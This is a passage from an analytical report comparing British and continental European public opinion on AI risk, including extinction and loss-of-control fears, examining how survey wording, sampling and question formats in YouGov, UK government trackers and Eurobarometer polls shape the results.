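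Whether it also hides a gap between countries depends on why worried people leave AI out. One reason is that AI competes with other threats, above all climate change, for the three places. Among Americans, 56% of Democrats chose climate change and 12% chose AI, compared with 12% and 18% of Republicans, so a 44-point difference on climate came with a 6-point difference in the opposite direction on AI. If competition explains all of the AI difference, the share choosing climate change would need to be roughly 20 points higher in a country than in Britain to make that country's AI share 3 points too low. European countries may differ by that much, but the effect of competition is probably weaker than this, since many Americans, like many Britons in 2022, named fewer than three threats. Republicans may also have had other reasons for choosing AI, and the survey interviewed too few of them to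 be sure that the 6-point difference is real.

More likely, people who are somewhat worried about AI leave it out because they don't consider it one of the *most* likely causes of extinction. Such mild worry could differ between countries without affecting the list. In the American poll of late 2024, concern was higher among people who said they knew a great deal about AI (49%) than in the public as a whole (36%), so a public that felt better informed might also have more worry that the list doesn't show. But English and colleagues report that similar shares of Britons (65%) and French people (66%) claimed to know a great deal or a fair amount about AI.

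A better test is to ask about extinction on a scale in several countries at once, as Public First did in September 2026. Germany and Spain were clearly below Britain in that poll, so the change of format revealed a gap. The highest and lowest countries were 10 points apart, and the margin of error on the difference between any two countries was about 3 points.

France, however, was again close to Britain, so the intensity objection has some force for Germany and Spain but very little for France. Even in Germany and Spain, most respondents gave the same answer as most British respondents.

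### Whether 2025 can stand in for 2023

The other difficulty is that the leaders' approaches diverged in 2023, but YouGov asked its continental respondents about extinction almost two years after the Bletchley Park summit. Perhaps Britons took the idea seriously first, and people in other countries caught up.

Opinion had time to change between the summer of 2023 and August 2025. English and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 500 million in March 2025 and 810 million by that November. A Dane or an Italian who answered YouGov's questions in August 2025 was much more likely to have used a tool like ChatGPT than one who answered in the summer of 2023, and had read two more years of news about AI.

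American opinion moved in the opposite direction over that period. In April 2023 YouGov found that 46% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, 10 points more than in late 2024. If concern fell similarly in Britain, a British lead in 2023 could have disappeared by 2025 without any change on the continent.

The list question gives a limited check for Britain. The share of Britons who thought AI a likely cause of extinction was 17% in June 2023 and at most 16% in August 2025. It did not rise, and may have fallen by as much as 8 points, over two years in which the British government held a summit on the dangers of advanced AI and set up an institute to study them.

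There is no similar check for the continent, because YouGov's nine-country survey has no 2023 counterpart. For the public-gap account to hold, continental shares in June 2023 must have been well below the British 17%, perhaps around 8 to 10%. This is possible, since the British share had been 7% only 16 months earlier, and the warnings that preceded its rise came mainly from English-speaking researchers and companies and may have taken longer to reach readers of other languages. But newspapers across Europe covered ChatGPT and the extinction statement that spring, which makes a lag of many months less likely. The 2025 results can't show whether there was such a lag, and they are better evidence about the two publics now than about the ones that Sunak and the EU's legislators faced.

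General unease in 2023 is even harder to infer from the 2025 survey, because British opinion has changed since 2023. The ONS found that 26% of adults in Great Britain saw more risks than benefits in AI in November 2023, 25% in August 2024 and 38% in June 2026. YouGov ran its survey during that rise, so some of the British pessimism it recorded about jobs and culture may have been quite new. If continental opinion grew more negative at a slower pace, British ministers in 2023 were addressing a public whose general unease was closer to its neighbours' than it was in 2025.

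## How the answer changes with the wording

Public First's risk scale produced much higher figures than YouGov's list of causes in mostly the same countries, but a year of alarming news came between the two surveys, so the wording may not explain the whole difference. American polls isolate the effect of wording better, because pollsters there have asked about extinction in several ways within weeks of each other.

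### Five questions in one month

In April 2023 Americans answered at least five versions of the question. YouGov asked how concerned they were and how likely they thought extinction was. Rethink Priorities (2023) then polled 2,444 adults on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and adjusted the results to match the US population.

| Question | Answers counted | US adults (%) |
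|---|---|---|
| YouGov: concern that AI will end the human race | Very or somewhat concerned | 46 |
| YouGov: likelihood that AI will cause extinction, no time limit | Very or somewhat likely | 44 |
| Rethink Priorities: likelihood within 50 years | Moderately likely or more | 22 |
| Rethink Priorities: likelihood within 10 years | Moderately likely or more | 9 |
| Rethink Priorities: single most likely cause of extinction | AI | 4 |

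The 22% and the 9% come from the same survey and differ only in the period asked about, so the time limit alone more than halved the share. YouGov's likelihood question had no time limit, so someone who expected AI to cause human extinction thousands of years from now could call it likely. Rethink Priorities also offered "slightly likely" as an answer, which people who were only slightly worried could choose without being counted in the 22%. The two organisations also used different panels, so I wouldn't attribute the whole gap between 44% and 22% to wording.

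The word "concerned" is also ambiguous. Rethink Priorities points out that a respondent might take it to mean how probable the outcome is, how bad it would be, or how anxious the thought makes them. In its own survey, only 28% said they worried a fair amount or more in daily life about AI's negative effects of any kind. Many of the 46% who said they were concerned about AI ending the human race were therefore probably agreeing that extinction would be a serious matter, rather than saying they actively worried about it.

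American voters showed a similar split three years later. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

### Why concern exceeds the list

YouGov used its concern scale and its list of causes in the United States about seven weeks apart in the summer of 2025. In late June, 43% of 1,112 adults said they were concerned about AI ending the human race, with 16% very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2025). In mid-August, 16% of 1,128 adults chose robots or AI from the list.

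The 27-point gap is far too large to be chance, since its margin of error is about 5 points even after allowing for weighting. Events are also unlikely to explain it. Concern had risen from 37% to 43% between March and June, but it would have had to fall by more than half in seven weeks to match the list.

Picking threats from a list measures how people rank AI against other dangers, while a question about concern measures how much AI worries them. Suppose a man gives nuclear war a 10% chance of wiping out humanity, climate change 8%, a pandemic 6% and AI 5%. He has good reason to be very concerned about a 5% chance of everyone dying, but he will pick the other three threats from the list. His neighbour thinks extinction is almost impossible but guesses that AI would be the cause if it ever happened. She picks AI and tells the pollster she isn't concerned.

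Many Americans were probably like the man. In April 2023, YouGov found at least four other possible causes of extinction that concerned more people than AI did, so anyone who ranked the causes in the same order as the country overall would have used up their three choices before reaching AI. That can't be the whole explanation, because at least a third of the people who named anything from YouGov's August list had a choice left and could have added AI.

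The concern scale may also pick up general unease about AI. When YouGov later asked about "a technology" ending the human race, 41% of Americans were concerned. Technology includes nuclear weapons as well as AI, so this figure should have been higher than the 43% for AI alone. In spring 2026, when YouGov (2026) asked Americans to tick words describing their feelings about advances in AI, 47% ticked "concerned". If concern about extinction were a specific belief, it should be much rarer than concern about AI in general. The surveys were months apart and used different formats, so this evidence is only suggestive.

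The answer options matter too. Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* (2025) reports that 69% of 1,509 US adults polled in the fortnight before YouGov's August survey were at least somewhat concerned about AI dominating humans. Verasight offered three degrees of concern (extremely, very and somewhat) but only one answer for people who weren't concerned. Only 41% were extremely or very concerned. Domination is also a milder outcome than extinction, and milder outcomes attract more agreement. In Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023), the 61% believed that AI *could* threaten civilisation.

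### What Britons name without a list

In Rethink Priorities' *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) asked people to name three things "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity in the next 100 years", without giving them a list to choose from. They recruited adults in Great Britain through Prolific between 31 July and 2 August 2024, with quotas for age, sex and ethnicity, and revealed the topic only after people had opened the survey. After quality checks, they had 1,452 respondents.

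To turn thousands of short written answers into percentages, Elsey and Moss had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, sort them into 18 causes, with extra categories for nonsense and anything else. The model rated how well each answer fitted its category and checked the result in a second pass. A human coder then confirmed or corrected the categories. The researchers then weighted the sample by age, ethnicity, gender, region, education and vote in the 2024 general election.

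An estimated 9% of British adults would name AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, 37% for pandemics and 25% for cosmic events such as asteroids. With 1,452 respondents, the AI figure has a margin of sampling error of about 1.5 points, or about 2 with a typical allowance for weighting.

These percentages depend partly on how the researchers defined the categories. Many people wrote "war" without saying what kind. When Elsey and Moss combined war with weapons of mass destruction, the share rose from 42% to 75%. The AI category includes "robots" but not "technology", which has its own category, so the 9% may leave out a few people who had AI in mind.

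The British share naming AI without a list was therefore about half the 17% who had picked it from YouGov's list in June 2023. The gap is wider as a share of all answers, roughly 3% against 8%, because people gave more answers without the list. About nine in ten of Elsey and Moss's respondents named three different causes, while YouGov's chose about two on average. The extra answers help to explain why climate change did better without a list (58% against 38%), and they should have helped AI too.

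Elsey and Moss suggest two reasons. People may not think of extinction from AI themselves but find it plausible when they see it on a list. Or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly, a fear that seeing it on a pollster's list would remove.

Rethink Priorities had looked for signs of such embarrassment in its 2023 American poll by asking people to guess what share of other people thought extinction from AI within ten years at least moderately likely, on the assumption that people who hide a view will still attribute it to others. The median guess was 13% and the average 18%, compared with the 9% who held the view themselves. This is compatible with some self-censorship, but people may instead overestimate how worried others are.

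A third possibility is that opinion changed between the two surveys. YouGov's 17% came from the week of the extinction statement, and Elsey and Moss did their survey 14 months later. By August 2025 the British share on YouGov's list was between 9% and 16%. If it had already fallen to 12% by the summer of 2024, for instance, the list would account for only 3 points of the 8-point difference.

Threats still compete with each other when respondents aren't given a list. Reform UK voters were the most likely to name AI, which surprised Elsey and Moss because the party's manifesto had not raised the subject. They suspect that Reform voters named AI more often because fewer of them named climate change, but they advise caution about the result.

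### The Dutch surveys

The closest continental equivalent comes from the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise public awareness of threats to human survival. Its researcher Alexia Georgiadis recruited 500 Dutch and American adults through Prolific, in ten surveys of 50 people each. Participants listed events that could cause human extinction within a century and estimated the chance that AI would cause it. They then read an article or watched a video about the danger and answered again.

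According to Elsey and Moss, about 11% of the Dutch respondents and 7% of the Americans named AI. The Dutch figure looks very close to Britain's 9%, but it is weak evidence of Dutch opinion. Even if half of the 500 participants were Dutch, the margin of error on the difference between the Dutch and British shares would be about 4 points, and it would be larger if fewer were Dutch. Prolific is an English-language platform, so its Dutch users are probably younger and better educated than Dutch adults in general.

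The dates are a bigger problem. Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* dates the American 7% to December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT. When the Observatory repeated the question with samples of 300, the American share was 12% in April 2023 and 15% in April 2024. If the Dutch share had also doubled, it would have been above 20% by the time Elsey and Moss surveyed Britain, much higher than the British share it appears to match.

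The early figures offer weak evidence on whether continental publics took up the idea more slowly than English-speaking ones. The Dutch share was 4 points higher than the American one, so there is no sign that the Dutch were slower. But that difference is within the margin of error, and the comparison is with the United States rather than Britain.

A later result comes closer to a like-for-like comparison. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to pause AI development, keeps a list of polls that includes further surveys by the Observatory. It lists the share aware of the danger as 19% in the Netherlands and the UK, alongside the 15% for the United States. If each country's result was 19%, from about 300 respondents, the difference between them would have a margin of error of about 6 points. A very large gap would then be unlikely, but one of 4 or 5 points would still be plausible. However, the list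 gives a single figure for both countries and may have combined their results, in which case the figure can't be used to compare them.

The 19% is also hard to reconcile with Elsey and Moss's 9%. The two surveys asked nearly the same question, apparently in the same year, and a 10-point difference is too large to be chance if the Observatory interviewed about 300 people. The Observatory counts "computers" as AI, which may be broader than Elsey and Moss's coding, but it seems unlikely that one person in ten gave that answer. Its American results also look high. They rose to 24% in December 2025, well above the 16% who had picked AI from YouGov's list that August, even though a list ought to make AI easier to name. The Observatory calls its method rough and warns that some participants don't take the questions seriously. Two unprompted surveys by different organisations can therefore differ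 as much as two surveys in different formats, so a Dutch figure from one shouldn't be compared with a British figure from the other.

In Georgiadis's experiment, these answers also changed easily. After a single article or video, participants' average estimate of the chance of extinction from AI rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and between 26% and 64% of them, depending on the item, either moved AI up their list or added it. They had answered the same questions minutes earlier and could probably guess what the researchers hoped to see, so the lasting effect is likely to be smaller.

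### Scales in Britain and on the continent

In December 2025, 75% of UK adults told YouGov they were concerned about AI as an eventual threat to humanity, including 29% who were very concerned. In summer 2025, 43% of Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race. The British question was easier to say yes to, because a threat to humanity need not succeed and could mean a disaster that most people survive. The gap therefore doesn't show that Britons are more fearful than Americans, and on YouGov's list, no country had a higher share naming AI than the United States.

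Britain and France were almost level in Public First's poll, where 62% of French adults saw at least a moderate risk. Comparing that 62% with the British 75%, which comes from a different scale, would repeat the same mistake and make Britain appear to lead by 13 points.

Campaign groups have commissioned British polls too, but those on PauseAI's list are mostly about what governments should do. In one, for the group AISCC, 83% said governments should make AI companies prove their models are safe before release. Such results are poor evidence of belief in catastrophe. In the Observatory's American research, support for a government-mandated pause reached 66%, although only 15% had named AI as a possible cause of extinction.

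Results from one question format can't be reliably converted into another, for example by multiplying a country's list result by the American ratio of 43 to 16, because the ratio differs even between American parties. Among Republicans, 18% chose AI from the list and 37% were concerned about a technology ending the human race, a ratio of about two to one. Among Democrats the figures were 12% and 46%, or nearly four to one. The comparison is rough because one question was about AI and the other about technology, but it gives an idea of the error. If 12% of Danes chose AI from the list, the Republican ratio would put concern in Denmark at 25% and the Democratic ratio at 46%. That 21-point range is twice the gap between the highest and lowest countries in Public First's poll.

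## What the UK government's own surveys ask and find

Two large UK government surveys ask people how they see AI. Both offer an answer about people losing control of AI, but neither offers human extinction. In August 2023, about a third of UK adults chose loss of control as one of AI's greatest risks, twice the 17% who had named AI as a likely cause of extinction in YouGov's poll that June. It therefore matters what respondents meant by losing control.

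### Two ways of finding respondents

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), later renamed the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, began its Public Attitudes to Data and AI tracker in late 2021. The unit belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). CDEI's *The tide is changing* (2023) describes the tracker as a "temperature check" that informs future policy. The research company Savanta ran four waves, each with more than 4,000 online interviews and about 200 telephone interviews with people who rarely go online or find it difficult. DSIT published the fourth wave in December 2024, and there is no sign of a fifth.

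DSIT's newer Public Engagement Survey has a much stronger sample. The fieldwork team wrote to 83,694 addresses chosen at random from the Royal Mail's list and invited up to four people at each to answer online (DSIT, 2026). The team also sent paper questionnaires to some addresses, particularly those in deprived areas and those where every resident was likely to be 65 or older.

| | Tracker | Public Engagement Survey |
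|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork | Four waves, November 2021 to August 2024 | November 2025 to March 2026 |
| Population | UK adults aged 18 or over | UK adults aged 16 or over |
| Recruitment | Volunteer online panel with quotas, plus telephone | Random addresses |
| Respondents | 4,225 to 4,947 online in each wave, about 200 by telephone | 30,698 online or on paper |
| Question about AI's risks | Choose up to three | Choose all that apply |
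| Option closest to catastrophe | Humans will lose control of AI | AI evolving until nobody can control it |

With 30,698 respondents, the margin of error on a share near 50% is about 0.6 points, or somewhat more after allowing for weighting and for similar views within households. Non-response is a bigger worry, because only about 21% of adults at the sampled addresses took part, and the other 79% may well have different views about technology.

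The tracker's telephone interviews give some idea of what an online panel misses. In 2024, 51% of telephone respondents expected AI to affect them personally for the worse, compared with 29% of the online sample. On AI's effect on society, 34% of telephone respondents and 33% of the online sample were negative. Only 77 telephone respondents answered these questions, so their margin of error is about 11 points. The gap on personal effects is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

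### One word for AI

Savanta asked people who had heard of AI to type one word for how they felt about it, with no list to choose from. The table shows percentages of valid answers, calculated from the counts in CDEI's *Public attitudes to data and AI*, which covers the third wave, and DSIT's *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024), which covers the fourth.

| Word | 2022 (%) | 2023 (%) | 2024 (%) |
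|---|---|---|---|
| Scary | 9 | 12 | 14 |
| Worry or worried | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Robot | 7 | 4 | 3 |

"Scary" was the most common word in all three years. The most common clearly positive word in 2024 was "good", at under 4%. None of the leading words refers to a specific harm, so the question measures general unease. Someone who types "scary" may be thinking of losing their job, fake videos or the end of the world.

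DSIT thinks the decline of "robot" may mean that people's ideas of AI have become less sensational and more realistic as more of them use chatbots. If so, greater familiarity didn't reassure them, because "scary" became more common over the same two years. The two trends also suggest that films about killer machines are not the main source of the growing unease, though word counts aren't enough to establish this.

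Some people who were hopeful about AI also found it scary. Of the 423 people who wrote "scary" in 2023, 53 expected AI to have a positive effect on society and 140 a negative one. The other 230, more than half, expected neither, so many of the people whom CDEI counted as neutral were uneasy.

### Why the neutral share fell from 58% to 20%

In 2023 CDEI reported that 58% of UK adults expected AI to have a neutral effect on society. A year later DSIT reported 20%, but the government had changed its definition of neutral, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

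In both years, people rated AI's effect on society from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive). DSIT says in a footnote that it grouped the scores differently in 2024.

| | Scores counted in 2023 | UK adults (%) | Scores counted in 2024 | UK adults (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0 to 3 | 25 | 0 to 4 | 33 |
| Neutral | 4 to 7 | 58 | 5 | 20 |
| Positive | 8 to 10 | 14 | 6 to 10 | 43 |

The published groups can't show whether opinion changed between the two years. The results would fit no change if, in both years, 29% of adults gave a score of 6 or 7 and 8% gave a score of 4. That is plausible, but other combinations would fit too. The ONS figures suggest that opinion didn't move much, since the share of adults in Great Britain who saw more risks than benefits in AI was almost the same in November 2023 and August 2024.

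By coincidence, both of the tracker's figures also appear in a single set of answers to the Public Engagement Survey. In the winter of 2025/26, 58% of adults gave AI a score from 4 to 7, and 20% gave it exactly 5. The scale was slightly different (it ran from 1 to 10), and the question was about AI's effect now rather than in future, but the same answers can make the public look mostly neutral or mostly decided, depending on which scores the analyst counts as neutral.

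The 2023 grouping also made the public look gloomier than it was. It counted a score of 3 as negative but a score of 7 as neutral, though both are two points from the middle of the scale. The 2024 grouping treats both sides equally and is better.

Readers who see only the headline figures can easily mistake the new grouping for a change in public opinion. The trade publication UKAuthority covered the 2023 results under the headline *Survey shows most people neutral on impacts of AI* and the 2024 results under *DSIT tracker shows public increasingly positive about AI*. These scores don't show that the public became more positive. The only trend they show is from 2022 to 2023, when CDEI used the same groups both times and the negative share rose from 20% to 25%, an increase larger than the margin of error on the difference, which is about 2 points.

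In 2024, more people expected good than harm from AI, even though the word they most often used for it was "scary". While 52% thought AI would be good for healthcare and 49% thought it would help to prevent crime, 44% thought it would make online news less trustworthy and 40% thought it would hurt job opportunities for people like them.

### Losing control of AI

In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement and less than three months before the Bletchley Park summit, Savanta asked 4,225 UK adults to choose up to three of the greatest risks from the use of AI in society. These are the main results in CDEI's report:

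| Risk | UK adults (%) |
|---|---|
| AI will take people's jobs | 45 |
| Loss of human creativity and problem-solving | 35 |
| Humans will lose control of AI | 34 |
| Use of AI for cyber-crime and terrorism | 23 |
| AI decisions that humans can't understand or explain | 23 |
| Biased AI that leads to unfair outcomes | 14 |

This is the best official evidence that some of the public shared Sunak's concerns. People chose loss of control, a theme of the 2023 Bletchley summit, more than twice as often as bias, a central concern of the EU's AI Act. The difference between loss of control and the loss of human creativity was within sampling error.

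But losing control of AI is a much broader idea than extinction. Someone could choose it because they worry about trading software crashing a market or doubt that Parliament can keep up with large technology companies. As with YouGov's list, people could also choose it without thinking the risk was large. YouGov's list, though, also included climate change and pandemics, which made people much less likely to choose AI, so the 34% and the 17% are compatible.

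CDEI described loss of control as an "existential" risk and put cyber-crime and terrorism in the same category. This is a broad use of the word, since most cyber-crime is theft or fraud and neither option mentioned human survival. CDEI's conclusion that recognition of existential risks was "widespread" is therefore an interpretation of answers to a less specific question.

The ranking also depended on the other options listed. DSIT added an option about AI using personal data without consent in 2024, so the 2023 list probably had nothing very similar. Privacy was the second most common concern in the Public Engagement Survey. A privacy option in 2023 might well have pushed loss of control into fourth place and reduced its 34%.

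CDEI thought the recent publicity about existential risk had probably influenced the answers. It gives no 2022 figure for the question, so readers can't check whether the concern existed before the publicity. DSIT mentions in its 2024 report that it added two options to the question, but doesn't discuss the answers. Even a figure from that wave would be hard to compare with the 34%, because the list of options was longer.

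The 2024 report includes an analysis of posts on the social network X. DSIT collected 3,539 posts about AI or data from the accounts of British news media and 9,121 posts about AI from X as a whole. Its researchers read about a third of the second set. They found that news accounts often presented AI's risks in a sensational style, with warnings of lost control or an existential threat. Many of these warnings were based on the remarks of one well-known technology figure. Posts from X as a whole covered surveillance, misinformation, fake media and cyber-attacks.

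These posts are weak evidence for the elite-gap account, even though newspapers repeated an industry leader's warning while everyone else discussed practical problems. DSIT used different searches for the two groups. News posts needed only to mention AI or data, whereas other posts also had to contain a word about jobs, healthcare, education or another topic related to the survey's questions on risks and benefits, which could have excluded many posts about extinction. People who post on X are also a poor sample of the public.

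### Concerns and laws in 2025/26

DSIT's new survey let people choose every concern that applied to them, while the tracker let them choose up to three, so the new figures are higher. Job losses concerned 63% of respondents, compared with 45% in 2023, but the change in the question could account for the whole increase.

The most common concern was inaccurate information (74%), followed by privacy and security (69%) and the spread of false or misleading information (64%). Deliberately misleading images and videos (62%) and harm to people's ability to think creatively or critically (57%) ranked just below job losses. Only 3% had no concerns. People might already have encountered most of these problems, since 59% of UK adults had used generative AI in the previous three months.

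The list also included "AI evolving to the point that it cannot be controlled", according to the paper questionnaire that DSIT published with the results. This wording is closer to the warnings of 2023 than the tracker's, because it describes a system whose own development puts it beyond control. But it doesn't mention extinction or any other consequence.

DSIT's commentary gives percentages for the six most common concerns but not for this one, so its share was presumably no higher than 57%. It could still have been a majority. The option comes last among the named concerns on the paper form, which may have reduced its share a little, but about nine in ten people answered online, where the order may have been different.

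The survey also has a question on whether government legislation is needed for four purposes:

| Legislation is needed to... | Strongly agree (%) | Tend to agree (%) | Total (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make AI systems safer | 59 | 21 | 80 |
| Improve transparency about AI development | 55 | 23 | 78 |
| Reduce bias in AI systems | 49 | 22 | 71 |
| Prevent AI replacing jobs | 50 | 21 | 71 |

The 80% for safety is the highest of the four, but it is not clear evidence of support for the British approach of 2023, because "safer" could refer to a superhuman system escaping control or to a chatbot giving bad medical advice. Respondents could support all four kinds of law, and most must have supported more than one. While the British government was warning the public about advanced AI, the public also wanted laws on transparency and bias, which are much more typical of the AI Act.

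Again, more people wanted regulation than were worried. At least 8% of adults wanted legislation to stop AI replacing jobs but had not ticked job losses as a concern. The true figure is probably higher, because some people who were concerned would not have wanted a law. All four items also use the agree/disagree format and mention no drawbacks to legislation. The totals are good evidence that few people oppose AI legislation, but not that 80% would accept slower or more expensive technology to get it.

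Independent research in Britain has focused on similar issues. In the British Social Attitudes series, Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025) studied how people's political orientation shapes their views of AI and its regulation, and presented AI as a question of power, equity and governance. NatCen's *How does public feel about artificial intelligence (AI)* describes a survey of a randomly recruited panel, conducted online and by telephone in October and November 2024. Respondents read a definition of AI, then answered questions about specific uses such as policing and deciding who is eligible for welfare. Thirty-one percent preferred humans to make and explain decisions, and many wanted humans to remain accountable for decisions made with AI.

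These results are about a different kind of human control, in which an official can overrule a computer and is accountable for the outcome. Some of the people who told Savanta that humans might "lose control of AI" may have been thinking of losing this kind of control. That worry is closer to the concerns behind EU law than to the fear of a system that no one can switch off.

### What the government did not ask

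The British government measured a fear related to catastrophe but didn't ask whether people believed AI could end humanity. Ministers may still have been right to raise the subject. Governments prepare for pandemics and volcanic eruptions on the advice of specialists, and a poll of the public would be a bad way to estimate the danger. A government can also reasonably lead opinion on a risk that few people have considered.

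The omission limits any claim that ministers were speaking for the public. From CDEI's results, a minister could have said that a third of UK adults (34%) saw loss of control as one of AI's greatest risks, but not how many feared extinction or whether that number was rising. Even the 34% figure appeared only in December 2023, a month after the summit. In his foreword to the report, Viscount Camrose, then minister for AI, mentioned disease, transport, extreme weather and the need for public trust, but no catastrophe.

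The tracker's purpose probably explains much of this. The government wanted people to trust and use AI, and CDEI designed its questions around that aim. In 2023 it also ran an experiment in which each person chose the use of AI they preferred in each of five pairs of scenarios. The AI's purpose explained about 61% of their choices, and the risks attached to it about 24%. The risks CDEI discusses include theft of personal information, bias and difficulty knowing who is responsible for a mistake. Most of these risks had less influence when the scenario included a safeguard, such as a promise to keep personal information secure. These results are useful for a department deciding how to introduce AI in hospitals, but much less useful for one preparing a summit on the dangers of the most advanced systems.

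Before the summit, the government commissioned one survey that could help compare Britain with the continent. CDEI's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety* presents a Deltapoll survey of nine countries, including France, Germany and Italy, and reports "widespread support for AI safety testing". Supporting testing is a way of supporting regulation, but it isn't evidence that people believe in catastrophe. If support was high in all nine countries, the continental publics at least had no strong objection to the policy Britain was promoting. But "widespread" could describe 60% in one country and 80% in another, so the summary alone can't show that British and continental opinion was the same.

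## What Eurobarometer asks and finds

Eurobarometer, the polling series of the EU institutions, is the nearest continental equivalent of the UK government's surveys. Departments of the European Commission can request one-off surveys of public opinion on their fields, called Special Eurobarometers. The employment department requested one on AI and work in spring 2024, and the research department requested one on science and technology that autumn. The regular samples no longer include Britain, but the Commission sometimes adds countries outside the EU. It added the UK to the science survey, so only that survey of the two allows a comparison of British and EU opinion.

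### How Eurobarometer finds and interviews people

The polling company Verian ran both surveys. In most countries it divides the territory by region and by how urban each area is, picks places at random and gives the interviewer a random starting address in each. The interviewer follows a set route, calls at every nth address and interviews one randomly selected member of the household aged 15 or over. If nobody is available, the interviewer returns up to three times. Interviewers don't mention the European Commission beforehand, which should stop people's views of the EU from affecting who takes part.

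Most interviews take place in people's homes, with video interviews in a few countries. The survey on work had 26,415 respondents in 27 member states, an average of 978 per country. At that sample size, the margin of error for shares near 50% is about 3 points for one country and more than 4 for the difference between two. The EU average weights countries by population.

This is a stronger way to find respondents than a volunteer panel, although it relies on interviewers keeping to their routes. But Eurobarometer's percentages aren't directly comparable with YouGov's online ones, especially because some of the AI questions have an obviously respectable answer, which people may be more inclined to give to an interviewer.

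### Robots and AI at work

The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025) presents the spring survey, Special Eurobarometer 554. Interviewers began by explaining what they meant by AI, with examples such as driverless cars, medical diagnosis and ChatGPT. Their examples of robots included automatic supermarket tills and machines that help surgeons.

Across the EU, 62% of respondents had a positive view of robots and AI in the workplace and 32% a negative one. The positive share ranged from 86% in Denmark to 48% in Greece and Portugal, and France was near the bottom with 53%.

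Most people saw both advantages and drawbacks. While 73% agreed that robots and AI increase the pace at which workers complete tasks, 66% expected them to destroy more jobs than they create and 61% thought they harm communication between colleagues. The European Commission's press release on the survey, *Commission survey shows that most Europeans support use of artificial intelligence* (2025), describes the first result as a belief that AI improves productivity. That is a generous reading, because a warehouse worker whose software makes her hurry could also agree that it increases the pace.

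Respondents were much more negative about software that makes decisions about workers:

| Use of digital technologies, including AI, at work | Positive (%) | Negative (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Improving workers' safety and security | 67 | 25 |
| Allocating tasks and managing shifts | 49 | 44 |
| Selecting job applicants | 36 | 57 |
| Monitoring workers | 31 | 63 |
| Firing workers automatically | 16 | 78 |

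Large majorities also thought it important to have rules protecting workers' privacy (82%), prohibiting fully automated decisions (74%) and limiting automated monitoring (72%). The AI Act addresses similar concerns, so EU legislators could fairly claim public support for that part of it. But opinion varied by country. Only 14% of Germans had a positive view of using such technologies to monitor workers, compared with 50% of Poles and 63% of the Maltese.

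### Why 84% agree that AI needs careful management

In the survey, 84% of respondents agreed that "robots and Artificial Intelligence are technologies that require careful management" (51% totally agreed and 33% tended to agree), while 12% disagreed. Interviewers offered no neutral answer and recorded "don't know" only when a respondent volunteered it.

The Commission's press release linked this 84% to protecting privacy and ensuring transparency in the workplace, but the statement mentions neither aim. It also doesn't specify who should manage AI or at what cost. A factory owner who wants to introduce robots gradually and someone who wants governments to ban them could both agree with it. A respondent who disagrees has to tell an interviewer that AI needs no particular care, and few people think that about any powerful technology.

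If agreement were a sign of fear, it should be lowest where people like AI most. The opposite is true of the countries at the extremes of the question on AI at work:

| | Positive about robots and AI at work (%) | Agree they need careful management (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 86 | 94 |
| Finland | 80 | 97 |
| Sweden | 79 | 95 |
| EU average | 62 | 84 |
| Portugal | 48 | 77 |

The lowest agreement was in Romania (67%) and Croatia (76%). Age shows the same pattern more weakly. People aged 15 to 24 were much more positive about AI at work than those aged 55 or over (74% against 54%) and slightly more likely to say it needs careful management (87% against 83%). The 84% who agreed overall therefore include many people who are enthusiastic about AI.

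Some of it may come from the habit of agreeing with whatever an interviewer reads out. The autumn survey, reported in the European Commission's *European citizens' knowledge and attitudes towards science and technology* (2025), included a test of this habit. Verian split the sample and gave each part one of two opposite statements about scientists. In one part, 68% agreed that scientists should intervene in political debate to make sure decisions take account of the evidence. In the other, 42% agreed that scientists should not intervene when decisions ignore the evidence. If everyone had a fixed view, the two shares could not add up to more than 100%, but they add up to 110%. This suggests that at least roughly one respondent in ten would have agreed with whichever statement they were given.

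The habit of agreeing with survey statements is unlikely to be the main reason 84% agreed that AI needs careful management. Pollsters usually find that habit strongest among people with less education, but agreement with this statement was higher among those who had stayed in education longer. A better explanation is that the statement is bland and easy to agree with.

Wording had an even bigger effect on the question about jobs. In the spring, 66% agreed that AI would destroy more jobs than it creates and 27% disagreed. In the autumn, Verian reversed the statement, so that AI and automation "will create more jobs than they will eliminate", and let people answer that they neither agreed nor disagreed. 40% gave the pessimistic answer, 30% the optimistic one and 26% the neutral one. The pessimistic share had fallen by more than a third, while the optimistic share had barely changed. There is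 little reason to think that Europeans became more optimistic over the summer, since the answers to the autumn question were almost the same as in 2021. Many of the 66% who agreed in the spring probably had no firm opinion.

Support for regulation also looks weaker when people have to choose between two statements. In the autumn survey, 54% of EU respondents wanted government to regulate science and technology tightly, and 44% wanted to let them operate freely in the marketplace. The question covered everything from vaccines to space travel, and "tightly" is stronger than "careful", so the 54% is not an estimate of support for AI regulation. It does show that people can agree almost unanimously on careful management and still split fairly evenly over strict rules.

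### The choice offered in 2026

The Commission also runs an annual survey for its Digital Decade programme, which sets digital targets for 2030. In the 2025 edition, 83% of EU respondents thought it important for public authorities to make sure that AI and other digital technologies respect people's rights and values (Lisbon Council, *Public Authorities Priorities Related to Digital Technologies*, 2025), though this aim, too, is hard to object to.

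In the 2026 edition, with fieldwork in February and March, respondents could choose between two statements, quoted in The Brussels Times' *Deepfakes, sovereignty and generative tools* (2026). One was that the development of AI "should be carefully regulated to ensure safety", even if its developers "face some constraints". The other was that governments should allow it "with as few restrictions as possible", even if this meant "some safety risks". Across the EU, 80% chose regulation and 15% chose as few restrictions as possible. In Belgium the split was 80% to 18%.

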